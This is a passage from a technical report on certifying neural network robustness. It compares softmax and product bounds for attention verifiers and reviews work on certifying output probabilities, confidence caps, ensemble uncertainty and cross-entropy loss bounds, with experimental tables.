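The gains were much larger in trained networks with CROWN as the baseline. Rezazadeh and Davoodi cut each MNIST image into 16 or 49 patches, treated each patch as one token (one position in the attention layer), and trained classifiers with a single attention layer. The binary networks distinguish the digits 0 and 1. The certified rates count only images that the network classifies correctly without perturbation.

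| Classifier | Perturbation | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, 16 tokens | ±0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Binary, 16 tokens | ±0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Binary, 16 tokens | ±0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Binary, 49 tokens | ±0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | ±0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | ±0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The rise from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent is an average over three training runs. Resampling those runs gives a gain between 39 and 67 points, so the gain is large, but three runs are too few to estimate it precisely. The task is also easy. On all ten digits with the same perturbation, Vertex-CROWN certifies about 1 per cent of images.

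The gain is much larger than on the synthetic problems, probably because a plane has no fixed lower limit. The weighted sum is an average of the coefficients, so its exact minimum never falls below the smallest one, however wide the boxes become. A plane on a wide box can fall far below zero, and CROWN then carries it back through the products of queries and keys, which loosens it further. In the binary 16-token network at ±0.05, the average lower bound on the margin was −74.5 for CROWN and −2.1 for Vertex-CROWN. Vertex-CROWN both bounds the softmax exactly and stops the backward pass there, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the two changes.

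Adding a residual connection and a small feed-forward network after the attention layer reduces the gain. For these full blocks, Rezazadeh and Davoodi ran both methods and kept the larger bound for each margin. They counted misclassified images as uncertified, so the certified rate cannot exceed the network's accuracy.

| Dataset (accuracy) | Perturbation | CROWN | Larger of both bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
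| Fashion-MNIST (70.8%) | ±0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (70.8%) | ±0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (70.8%) | ±0.03 | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, smaller network (67.2%) | ±0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey (34.6%) | ±0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

For the larger Fashion-MNIST network, which classifies small pictures of clothing, the Vertex-CROWN bound beat the CROWN bound on 31 per cent of the correctly classified images at ±0.01 and on 99.7 per cent at ±0.02. Planes are thus adequate while the score boxes are narrow, but the exact method more often gives the better bound as they widen.

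This combination takes about ten times as long as CROWN alone. On full MNIST blocks, using an RTX 5090 graphics card, it took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN. The sort and sweep of Vertex-Softmax took an estimated 0.0002 of the 1.13 seconds.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi checked whether floating-point rounding could have changed a result by looking for margins between 0 and 0.0001 in the larger Fashion-MNIST network at ±0.02, and found none. All the trained networks had a single attention block and no layer normalisation, and Rezazadeh and Davoodi do not claim that the gains extend to deep transformers.

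### Comparison with tuned slopes and branch and bound

Plain CROWN is a weak baseline because α-CROWN can tune the slopes of the planes for each property. Rezazadeh and Davoodi therefore ran α-CROWN and, in two settings, also ran branch and bound with a limit of 600 seconds per problem. The table gives certified rates on small attention blocks, where d is the number of features per token.

| Setting | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Vertex-CROWN |
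|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 4, d = 16, ±0.03 | – | 74.2% | – | 74.2% |
| K = 6, d = 16, ±0.03 | – | 58.3% | – | 59.1% |
| K = 4, d = 16, ±0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| K = 4, d = 32, ±0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Residual attention, ±0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | – | 33.7% |
| Residual attention, ±0.05 | 0.0% | 6.7% | – | 16.3% |

Tuning the slopes thus recovers much of what plain CROWN loses. In the first row, α-CROWN and Vertex-CROWN certify equally many problems, and α-CROWN has the slightly higher average bound (0.291 against 0.281). Vertex-CROWN leads clearly only with the larger perturbation or the larger d. Those two rows have 24 problems each, and Vertex-CROWN certifies 3 more than α-CROWN in one and 6 more in the other.

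On the residual attention block at ±0.03, α-CROWN's average bound is −0.455, much better than Vertex-CROWN's −2.631. Rezazadeh and Davoodi attribute this to the slopes having more room to improve the bound. The residual connection also contributes, because Vertex-CROWN ignores its link with the attention output, while planes keep it. At ±0.05, Vertex-CROWN is better. The published combination of the two approaches uses plain CROWN, and a natural next step would be to use α-CROWN instead.

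Branch and bound left about half of its problems unsolved. On the K = 4, d = 16 problems at ±0.05, it proved 12 of 24, left 10 undecided and failed with an error on 2. It averaged 268 to 395 seconds per problem, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 for α-CROWN and 0.03 to 0.07 for Vertex-CROWN.

### How much of the looseness comes from softmax

Small examples earlier in this report isolated the losses that remain even with an exact softmax bound, which come from the score box, treating values separately, and minimizing each row separately. Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured these losses on tiny attention problems with a two-dimensional input, where a dense grid of inputs gives a close estimate of the true minimum. Each number is an average loss in the lower bound at a perturbation of ±0.20.

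| Problem | LSE instead of exact softmax | Score box | Separate values | Separate rows | Later ReLU layer | Left after exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row of attention | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.157 | – | – | 0.205 |
| Two rows with a residual connection | 0.168 | 0.228 | – | 0.151 | – | 0.379 |
| ReLU layer after attention | – | – | – | – | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The last column is the sum of the losses from sources other than the softmax relaxation. A verifier with the LSE bounds would therefore lose about 0.253 in total on the first problem and 0.547 on the second, with softmax responsible for 19 and 31 per cent. The first share is within the 13 to 20 per cent range from the synthetic test, which used a different method and far more problems.

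Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that the value bounds and the later layers dominate the remaining loss. This fits the first and third rows, but the score box is the largest loss in the second. Each score is a dot product, so the score box can be loose because the bounds on products are loose, because it ignores correlations between the scores, or both. The decomposition does not separate these causes. Its inputs are also far smaller than real images or sentences, so the shares indicate only a rough order of size.

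### Tighter bounds on the products

Every attention layer multiplies perturbed quantities twice, first queries by keys to get the scores and then weights by values to get the output. Tighter bounds on these products should therefore help certification even if the softmax bound stays the same, and two 2026 papers tested this.

Both start from the product planes of Shi and colleagues. Let x and y lie in intervals with midpoints m_x, m_y and half-widths h_x, h_y, and write a = (x − m_x)/h_x and b = (y − m_y)/h_y, so that a and b run from −1 to 1. There are two best lower planes for xy. One lies below the product by h_x·h_y·(1 + a)(1 + b) and the other by h_x·h_y·(1 − a)(1 − b). Weighted averages of the two form a family with a parameter θ between −1 and 1, and their gap is

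h_x·h_y·(1 + ab − θ(a + b)).

The mean gap is h_x·h_y for every θ because a, b and ab average to zero over the rectangle. A verifier can therefore tune θ to choose where on the rectangle the plane is tight without changing the mean gap.

Huang and colleagues tune this family and also try a second one. They derive the best convex quadratic lower bound on xy, whose gap is h_x·h_y·(1 − (a² + b²)/2). This bound is exact at all four corners, and its mean gap is only two thirds of h_x·h_y. They propagate a tangent plane to the bound and tune the tangent point.

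The better quadratic does not lead to better planes. For a tangent point where a + b = θ, the gap of the tangent plane is

h_x·h_y·(1 + ab − θ(a + b) + θ²/2).

When θ lies between −1 and 1, the tangent plane is the averaged plane with the same θ, lowered by h_x·h_y·θ²/2. When θ is outside that range, the averaged plane at the nearer end, −1 or 1, is at least as tight at every point of the rectangle. The tangent planes therefore never improve on the averaged planes. Tangents to the softmax bounds had the same weakness.

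Huang and colleagues measured certified radii on Yelp and SST networks with one to three layers, using 60 combinations of sentence and perturbed word for Yelp and 50 for SST. The averaged planes gave a larger average radius than the tangents in all 18 settings, and the tangents gave a smaller average radius than the original fixed planes in five of them. The table gives the average ℓ2 radii.

| Dataset | Layers | Fixed planes | Tangents to the quadratic | Averaged planes |
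|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 |
| SST | 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 |
| SST | 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 |

Across all settings, the averaged planes improved the average radius by 0.3 to 10 per cent. Tuning the planes took up to 100 seconds per check of a 3-layer network, compared with up to 21 seconds with fixed planes.

The verifier BuFFeT uses the same averages of two planes and keeps the bounds from earlier work for the other operations. Liu and colleagues, who developed it, compared it with CROWN-BaF on ten networks trained on SST and Yelp, including TinyBERT, a compact language model with 4 layers. They ran 140 single-word tasks per network and recorded the largest ℓ1 perturbation each method could verify.

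With one layer, BuFFeT matched CROWN-BaF on SST and did slightly better on Yelp. With six layers, the version that tunes the weights by gradient descent verified perturbations up to 3.6 times as large. A version that takes less computation, picking one of the two planes by a fixed rule, verified perturbations up to 1.8 times as large. On TinyBERT the largest ratio was about 2.7. These ratios come from the best individual tasks, so typical gains are smaller.

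The tuned version was worse than the baseline on one of the 1,400 tasks, which can happen because the tuning may stop at a poor solution. The tuned version took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long as CROWN-BaF. On the 6-layer SST network, the average time rose from 11 to 974 seconds. The fixed rule added only 10 to 70 per cent to the running time.

The published radii do not show whether tighter bounds on the products matter more than tighter bounds on softmax. GaLileo's softmax planes increased the radii by up to 9 per cent on 3-layer SST networks and by 13 to 33 per cent on 3-layer Yelp networks. The tuned product planes of Huang and colleagues increased them by about 3 per cent on SST and about 9 per cent on Yelp. But GaLileo's baseline, CROWN-BaF, is looser than the backward propagation that Huang and colleagues started from, which left more room for improvement. The networks also differed. Both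 kinds of improvement are larger at six layers, since tighter bounds in one layer narrow the boxes in the next.

The loss from products is probably larger than the product experiments show. Every plane in the averaged family has the same mean gap, so tuning only moves the tight region to where it helps prove the property. Even the best plane in the family bounds each product separately, although an attention score sums one product for each coordinate of the query and key, and these products all depend on the same input.

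## Verifying output probabilities and confidence

A verifier can ignore the final softmax when proving that the predicted class stays the same, but not when proving how large a probability is, because each probability depends on all the scores. For example, if x_1 exceeds every other score by exactly 1, p_1 is 0.576 with three classes and 0.232 with ten.

Even the predicted class depends on softmax when a system averages the probabilities of several networks. Suppose three two-class networks produce score differences (class 1 minus class 2) of 6, −2 and −2. The average difference is 0.67, which favours class 1, but the average probability of class 1 is 0.41, so the system predicts class 2.

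### Which probability conditions are convex

Taking logarithms turns the condition p_1 ≥ t into

LSE(x) − x_1 ≤ log(1/t).

The left-hand side is convex, so the scores that satisfy the condition form a convex set. This also follows from the log-concavity of p_1. The opposite condition, p_1 ≤ t, does not give a convex set when there are three or more classes. For example, p_1 is 0.422 at both endpoints used earlier to show that p_1 is not convex, but 0.452 at their midpoint, so the endpoints satisfy p_1 ≤ 0.43 and the midpoint does not. With two classes, both conditions are linear, because p_1 depends only on x_1 − x_2.

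A verifier proves a claim by showing that nothing violates it, so what matters is the shape of the set it has to search.

| Role of the condition | Scores to search | Convex for K ≥ 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a cap, p_1 ≤ t | p_1 > t | Yes |
| Prove a floor, p_1 ≥ t | p_1 < t | No |
| Assume p_1 ≥ t and prove something else | p_1 ≥ t | Yes |
| Assume p_1 ≤ t and prove something else | p_1 ≤ t | No |

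Suppose the earlier layers force the two score differences in the example, each in [−2, 0], to add up to −2. The sum of exponentials is smallest (1.736) when both differences are −1 and largest (2.135) when one is 0 and the other is −2. The true range of p_1 is therefore 0.468 to 0.576, while the constant bounds give 0.333 to 0.787.

A convex solver finds the cap of 0.576 exactly. A verifier that propagates planes can find it too. The entropy bound LSE(x) ≥ x·q + H(q) holds for every probability vector q, so

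p_1 ≤ exp(x_1 − x·q − H(q)).

The exponent is affine in the scores, so the verifier can propagate it back through the network. If q is the softmax output at the midpoint, the formula gives 0.576. The best q gives the same cap as the convex solver whenever the set of possible scores is convex and bounded. This holds because the exponent is affine in the scores and convex in q, so a minimax theorem allows swapping the maximum over the scores with the minimum over q.

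To verify a floor on p_1, the verifier has to enlarge the search region to make it convex. Replacing each exponential with its chord changes the violation condition SE(x̃) > 1/t into the linear condition C(x̃) > 1/t, which is equivalent to using L^ER as the lower bound on p_1. In the example, C is 2.135 everywhere on the line, which gives a floor of 0.468. This floor is exact only because the worst points lie at the ends of the intervals, where the chords meet their curves. The softmax relaxation usually makes a floor looser, but it need not loosen a cap.

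### Capping the confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's confidence is its largest output probability. A network trained on ten kinds of object still divides its probability among those ten kinds when given a picture of something else, and its confidence is often high. A system that refers low-confidence cases to a person needs the confidence to be low on such out-of-distribution inputs, even after an attacker alters them slightly.

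Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, train image classifiers with a provable cap on confidence for every change of up to ε per pixel. The cap is the largest of the constant upper bounds p̄_k over the K classes. Computing p̄_k requires intervals for the differences between class scores. Because the last layer is linear, each difference is a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, so they subtract the two classes' rows of weights before applying interval arithmetic. If two classes put the same weight on a neuron, its contribution cancels instead of widening the interval.

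The cap uses only intervals, so it can be looser than a bound that also uses convexity (0.787 instead of 0.576 in the example above). However, intervals take little enough computation to recompute at every training step, and training tightens them.

Minimising the cap directly failed numerically in early training because the bounds on the differences were too large. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore replace the sum of exponentials with K times its smallest term, which gives

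log(confidence) ≤ D − log K,

where D is the largest upper bound on any score difference. They say that this is often close to the original cap because one term dominates the sum. The algebra suggests the opposite, since K times the smallest term equals the sum only when all the terms are equal. On the example box, D is 2 and the simplified cap is e²/3 = 2.46, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The simplification still works as a training target because both caps reach their minimum, 1/K, when all the scores are equal throughout the neighbourhood.

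Training adds a loss of log(D²/2 + 1) on unfamiliar images to the usual loss on the classifier's own images. The unfamiliar images are 50 million pictures from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. Some of them show the same kinds of object as the classifier's own data, and forcing low confidence on these would harm the classifier. One variant, GOOD_80, therefore applies the worst-case loss only to the 80 per cent of unfamiliar images in each batch with the lowest loss and trains on the rest without perturbation.

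The perturbation sizes were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, GOOD_80 guarantees that confidence stays below 22.7 per cent when each pixel value changes by at most 0.01. The lowest possible confidence is 10 per cent. Bitterwolf and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy on the original task, whereas training for certified robustness usually reduces accuracy.

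A follow-up, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), also certifies upper limits on confidence around unfamiliar images. It adds a remedy for networks that remain overconfident far from the training data.

### Probabilities averaged over random weights

A Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a probability distribution each time it runs, and a network with Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons. In both cases, the prediction is the average softmax output over many runs. Berrada and colleagues verify claims about this average, such as that no class's expected probability exceeds a given threshold. Treating the randomness as if an attacker controlled it would give sound but loose bounds, because it ignores the averaging.

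Let z_0 be the input, z_1, …, z_n the outputs of the layers, and p_k the softmax output for class k, computed from z_n. Their method chooses a function λ_i for each layer and bounds the average by a sum of separate maxima:

E[p_k] ≤ max E[λ_1(z_1) | z_0] + Σ_{i=1}^{n−1} max (E[λ_{i+1}(z_{i+1}) | z_i] − λ_i(z_i)) + max (p_k − λ_n(z_n)).

Each maximum runs over the interval bounds for one layer. Without the maxima, the λ terms would cancel on average and leave exactly E[p_k]. Taking each maximum separately can only increase the total, so every choice of functions gives a sound upper bound on E[p_k]. The verifier then adjusts the functions by gradient descent to lower this bound. In most of the experiments the functions are linear, and every maximum except the one containing the softmax has a simple closed form.

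The softmax term requires the maximum of μ·p − λ·x over a box of scores, where μ contains the weights on the outputs and λ the slopes of the last function. Without λ·x, checking K + 1 corners would be enough. The linear term can move the maximum into the interior of the box, because the derivative with respect to x_i, p_i·(μ_i − μ·p) − λ_i, can be zero there. Berrada and colleagues find the exact maximum as follows.

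1. Place each score at its lower end, at its upper end or strictly between the two. There are 3^K ways to do this.
2. Write κ for μ·p. Setting the derivatives to zero gives p_i = λ_i/(μ_i − κ) for every score in between. Substituting these into the definition of κ leaves one polynomial equation in κ.
3. Convert each solution back into scores, discard those outside the box, and keep the largest value of μ·p − λ·x.

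With ten classes there are 59,049 cases, and they report solving such problems in milliseconds on a cluster of processors. With 100 classes there would be about 5 × 10^47. Verifying a cap on one class's probability doesn't need this enumeration. For a fixed x_1, the problem can be solved by the same search over one number τ that earlier gave the best offset for an upper plane, so the verifier would have to search over only x_1 and τ.

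The experiments measured how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The guaranteed AUC uses the certified caps on confidence for the unfamiliar images. These images were letters for the MNIST networks and CIFAR-100 pictures for the CIFAR-10 network.

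| Network | Perturbation | Guaranteed AUC, bound propagation | Guaranteed AUC, Lagrangian | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, MNIST | ±0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Bayesian, MNIST | ±0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| Dropout (LeNet), MNIST | ±0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| Dropout (VGG-64), CIFAR-10 | ±0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

The guarantee is better than guessing only in the first row. The gap between the guarantee and the attack result is large in every row, but the attacks were probably not the strongest possible. For the Bayesian network, the AUC under attack rises slightly with the perturbation size, even though a larger neighbourhood can only help the attacker.

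Berrada and colleagues also certified predictions of Bayesian neural networks on MNIST. For a network with one layer of 512 neurons at ±0.025, the certified rate rose from 60.2 to 74.6 per cent, and the running time rose from 16 to about 540 seconds.

### Properties that assume high confidence

Robustness proofs usually cover the neighbourhood of one given input. No useful classifier can be robust at every input, because two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires nearby inputs to get the same class only when the confidence at one of them exceeds a threshold κ. A fairness version compares inputs that differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and are close in everything else.

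Both properties relate two runs of the network, so the verifier analyses two copies side by side. Athavale and colleagues use Marabou, a verifier that handles piecewise-linear constraints exactly, and therefore need a piecewise-linear substitute for softmax. They start from

p_1 = σ(x_1 − LSE(x_2, …, x_K)),

where σ is the logistic sigmoid. A sum of K − 1 positive terms is at least its largest term and at most K − 1 times that term. With M = max(x_2, …, x_K), this gives

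σ(x_1 − M − log(K − 1)) ≤ p_1 ≤ σ(x_1 − M).

At the midpoint of the worked example, x_1 − M is 1, and the lower and upper bounds are 0.576 and 0.731. The lower bound equals the true value because x_2 and x_3 are tied. The upper bound approaches the true value when one competing input is much larger than the other competing inputs.

The paper prints the lower bound with +log(K − 1), which is not a lower bound because it would give 0.845 at the midpoint. The sign should be minus, which is consistent with the error formula in the paper's appendix.

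Neither bound is convex or concave in general, but Marabou does not require either property because it splits the problem into cases. It can represent the maximum exactly, and 35 line segments approximate the sigmoid to within 0.005.

The distance between the two bounds depends on x_1 − M. Its largest value is

(√(K − 1) − 1) / (√(K − 1) + 1),

which is 0 for two classes, 0.172 for three, 0.333 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify the property at confidence κ, Athavale and colleagues run the check at κ minus this error. Their soundness theorem also requires the approximate confidence to exceed 1/2. With five classes, that leaves only thresholds above about 0.83, and with ten classes it leaves none. They state that their method handles only networks with two to five outputs.

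The experiments used four networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on tables of personal data. One predicts credit risk from a German dataset, and the others predict income, bar exam results and reoffending. The credit network is robust at confidence 0.75 and above. A binary search found this threshold in 45 seconds. For the other three, Marabou proved robustness at confidence above 0.5 in at most 50 seconds per query.

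Fairness was harder to prove for the reoffending network, which uses the COMPAS data and has three outputs. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, Marabou took 171 minutes to prove the property at a threshold of 0.999. At lower thresholds it found a counterexample whose real confidence was 0.969. The range between 0.969 and 0.999 remains undecided because of error in the softmax approximation. With gender as the attribute, Marabou found counterexamples at every threshold.

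A network that is never confident satisfies such a property trivially. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this and point to separate work on calibration, which trains networks so that their confidence matches their accuracy.

### Agreement between two networks

Engineers often prune a network, which means removing some of its weights, to make it smaller and faster. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, prove that the pruned network predicts the same class as the original wherever the original's confidence is at least t, for a threshold t of at least 1/2. They limit the requirement to these inputs because pruning typically changes some predictions over a large set of inputs.

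Here the verifier assumes p_1 ≥ t, which is a convex condition on the original network's scores. Teuber and colleagues replace it with K − 1 linear ones. If p_1 ≥ t, then p_j ≤ 1 − t for every other class, and since x_1 − x_j = log(p_1/p_j),

x_1 − x_j ≥ log(t/(1 − t)) for every j ≥ 2.

For t = 0.9, the top score x_1 must exceed every other score by at least 2.197. These conditions are equivalent to σ(x_1 − M) ≥ t, where M is the largest of the other scores and σ(x_1 − M) is the upper bound of Athavale and colleagues. Writing the conditions in terms of the scores removes the sigmoid, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate it with line segments.

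The linear conditions also admit some inputs on which the original network is less confident than t. The lowest confidence they admit, when all the other scores tie, is

t / (t + (K − 1)(1 − t)).

For t = 0.9, the lowest confidence that the approximation of Teuber and colleagues allows is 0.818 with three classes and 0.5 with ten. The difference from t equals the distance between the two maximum-based bounds at that confidence. Athavale and colleagues subtract the largest such distance over all confidences, so the approximation of Teuber and colleagues is never looser. It also gets tighter as t approaches 1. With ten classes and t = 0.99, the lowest confidence it allows is 0.917.

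More linear conditions would tighten the approximation further. Because the exponential is convex, p_1 ≥ t implies that the score of class 1 exceeds the average of any m other scores by at least log(m·t/(1 − t)). With ten classes, there are 511 such conditions. Teuber and colleagues use only the nine with m = 1, which allow confidences as low as 0.5 when t = 0.9. Using all 511 raises that minimum to 0.833.

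VeryDiff passes a zonotope of inputs through both networks and tracks the difference between corresponding neurons layer by layer. For each pair of classes k and j, a linear program searches for an input where the original network ranks k first with the required lead and the pruned network ranks j above k. If no pair has such an input, the networks agree wherever the original has that lead. Otherwise the tool splits the input set and repeats the check.

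The required lead makes the tracked differences useful. If pruning changes the lead of one class over another by at most 2, an original lead of at least 2.197 stays positive, so the prediction cannot change. Without the confidence condition, the original lead could be close to zero, and only a bound of zero on the change would prove that the prediction stays the same. Teuber and colleagues confirmed in experiments that tracking the differences does not help to prove complete agreement.

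Finding a violation of the confidence-based property is still NP-hard. VeryDiff nevertheless certified 327 per cent more queries than α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier that combines tuned linear bounds with branch and bound. For pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the median speedup was more than 300-fold. The proofs apply to ReLU networks with a single softmax at the end. They guarantee the pruned network's class but not its confidence, because that would require a lower bound on the confidence.

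### Worst-case uncertainty of an ensemble

A deep ensemble averages the output probabilities of several separately trained networks, mainly to get better estimates of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues bounded how bad these estimates can become when an attacker perturbs the input. They measured quality with two scores, where lower is better.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −log p_y, where y is the true class and p_y its averaged probability. The NLL is largest where p_y is smallest, so the verifier minimises p_y, which is linear in the softmax outputs. This gives a lower bound on p_y that depends on the softmax relaxation.

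The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

(1 − p_y)² + Σ_{k≠y} p_k² = 1 − 2p_y + Σ_k p_k².

Because the score is convex in the probabilities, maximising it directly is not a convex problem. Wei and colleagues replace each square with its chord between the constant bounds on p_k, which gives the affine upper bound

1 − 2p_y + Σ_k [(p̲_k + p̄_k)·p_k − p̲_k·p̄_k].

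For an ensemble, p̲_k and p̄_k are averages over its networks. In the worked example with class 1 as the true class, the worst Brier score on the box is 0.667, at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The affine bound at that point is 0.710, so the chords loosen the bound even when the softmax outputs are exact.

Wei and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and bounded both scores for the first 100 test images. They relaxed the ReLU layers linearly and solved the whole problem with a general-purpose convex solver. The "ER" column pairs L^ER with U^LSE, so it differs from the "LSE*" column only in the lower bound. All values are averages over the images.

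| Dataset and score | Without perturbation | Perturbation | Linear | ER | LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, NLL | 0.105 | 2/256 | 0.265 | 0.261 | 0.251 |
| MNIST, NLL | 0.105 | 3/256 | 0.442 | 0.433 | 0.420 |
| MNIST, Brier | 0.048 | 2/256 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| MNIST, Brier | 0.048 | 3/256 | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.234 |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 1.538 | 2/256 | 2.118 | 2.014 | 2.028 |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 1.538 | 3/256 | 2.569 | 2.433 | 2.474 |
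| CIFAR-10, Brier | 0.690 | 2/256 | 0.971 | 0.917 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10, Brier | 0.690 | 3/256 | 1.170 | 1.114 | 1.120 |

The better of the two nonlinear pairs lowered the bound by 3 to 6 per cent in every setting, including those at 4/256. L^LSE* was at least as good as L^ER on MNIST, and L^ER was better on CIFAR-10.

A classifier that gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1 has an NLL of 2.303 and a Brier score of 0.9. At 3/256 on CIFAR-10, even the best bounds are worse than these values, so they do not guarantee that the attacked ensemble is more informative than a uniform guess. At 2/256, the NLL bounds are better than the uniform value, but the Brier bounds are slightly worse.

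On one processor, the average time per image on MNIST was 10.9 seconds with the linear bounds and about 92 seconds with either nonlinear pair. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 19.5 and about 95 seconds. Wei and colleagues used an off-the-shelf solver and caution that the times show only that the problems are tractable. They also tried bounding each network of the ensemble separately. This is faster, but the bounds are looser because the networks may then reach their worst cases at different inputs.

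## Bounding the cross-entropy loss

Wei and colleagues bounded the negative log-likelihood of ensembles. For a single network, this is the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers are normally trained to minimise. An upper bound on this loss over all allowed perturbations gives a guarantee for one input. The bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so training can also minimise it directly.

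### The loss as a function of score differences

For an input whose true class is y, the loss is −log p_y. In terms of the scores,

loss = LSE(x) − x_y = log S, with S = 1 + Σ_{j≠y} e^{x_j − x_y}.

The loss is the LSE of the score differences, so it is convex and increases in every difference. Over a box of differences, the worst case is therefore the upper corner:

worst loss = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} e^{ũ_j}) = −log p̲_y.

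In the worked example with y = 1, the loss is 0.551 at the midpoint and log 3 = 1.099 in the worst case. The worst-case value is exact, so a verifier given only the box does not need to relax softmax.

The true set of score differences is usually smaller than the box, and finding the largest loss over the true set is as hard as proving a lower bound on p_y.

Loose intervals make the bound on the loss almost equally loose. If the largest upper endpoint D is positive, the worst-case loss lies between D and D + log K. In one of the two-class experiments above, CROWN's average lower bound on the lead of the correct class was −74.5, which corresponds to a loss of 74.5. Assigning each class a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.693.

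### The loss at the certified margins

The margin over class j is x_y − x_j, where x is the vector of scores and y is the true class. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) showed how to turn lower bounds on the margins into an upper bound on the loss. Their argument requires that adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and that raising the score of a wrong class never lowers the loss. Cross-entropy meets both conditions.

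1. Subtract x_y from every score. The loss stays the same, the true class now has score 0, and every other class has minus its margin.
2. Prove a lower bound m̲_j on each margin that holds for every allowed perturbation.
3. Replace each margin with its lower bound. This raises the scores of the wrong classes or leaves them unchanged, so the loss cannot fall.

The result is

loss ≤ log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} e^{−m̲_j}),

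which is the upper-corner formula with ũ_j = −m̲_j. Any sound verifier can supply the margins. Wong and Kolter relax each ReLU to linear constraints, which turns each margin into a linear program. Instead of solving the program, they evaluate one feasible point of its dual, which takes a backward pass through a network with the same weights.

Bounding the margins directly in the verifier tightens the loss bound, just as it tightens the constant p̲_y. If both margins in the example are at least 0.3, the loss bound falls from 1.099 to 0.909.

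The bound is still loose when different margins are smallest at different inputs. Suppose again that the earlier layers force the two differences in the example to add up to −2. The smallest p_1 is then 0.468, so the true worst loss is 0.759. The margin bound remains 1.099 because it sets both differences to 0, the largest value each can reach on its own.

### Loss fusion

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi et al., 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA and loss fusion, a technique that treats S as the network's only output instead of bounding the margins one at a time. Replacing each exponential with its chord gives S ≤ C(x̃), the chord bound from the ER construction with class y in place of class 1.

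C(x̃) is a single affine function of the scores, with the chord slope s̃_j as the coefficient on x_j and −Σ s̃_j as the coefficient on x_y. The verifier propagates this function back to the input in a single pass, finds its maximum S̄ over the allowed perturbations, and reports log S̄. This is a valid upper bound on the loss because the logarithm is increasing.

C(x̃) is also the denominator of L^ER, so loss fusion uses the ER lower bound on p_y in another form: log C = −log L^ER. Because C is already affine, the verifier can propagate it directly, without a tangent plane to L^ER. On the example box, the midpoint tangent to L^ER has a minimum of 0.279, which corresponds to a loss of 1.277, while the fused bound is 1.099, the exact worst case. An attention layer cannot propagate C directly in this way, because the layers after it need bounds on the probabilities themselves.

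### The cost with many classes

Bounding K − 1 margins requires propagating K − 1 affine functions through the network. According to Xu and colleagues, this takes about K times as long as an ordinary pass, while the time for the fused bound does not grow with K. They compared the two on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. The table gives seconds per training epoch on four GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards, with the largest batch that fitted in memory for each method. Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation of the verifiers and computes one interval per neuron, layer by layer.

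| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | IBP | One function per margin | Loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-7 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 46.5 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 6.8 | 19.7 | 130.4 | 43.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CNN-7 | 22.2 | 56.5 | 4,344 | 98.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNeXt | 21.5 | 59.4 | 5,581 | 119.3 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, fusion was about 45 times as fast, and much of the speedup came from lower memory use. Without fusion, only 12 images fitted in a batch, compared with 500 or 600 with it, and two larger networks did not fit in memory at all.

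### When fusing is tighter and when it is looser

With the same intervals for the differences, the fused bound is at most the margin bound, because L^ER is never below the constant p̲_y. Xu and colleagues prove this as a theorem, although they mistakenly call the upper bound on S a lower bound in the main text (the appendix is correct). The proof also requires the backward pass to be no looser than the intervals it starts from. For ReLU networks, using zero as the lower line of each ReLU ensures this.

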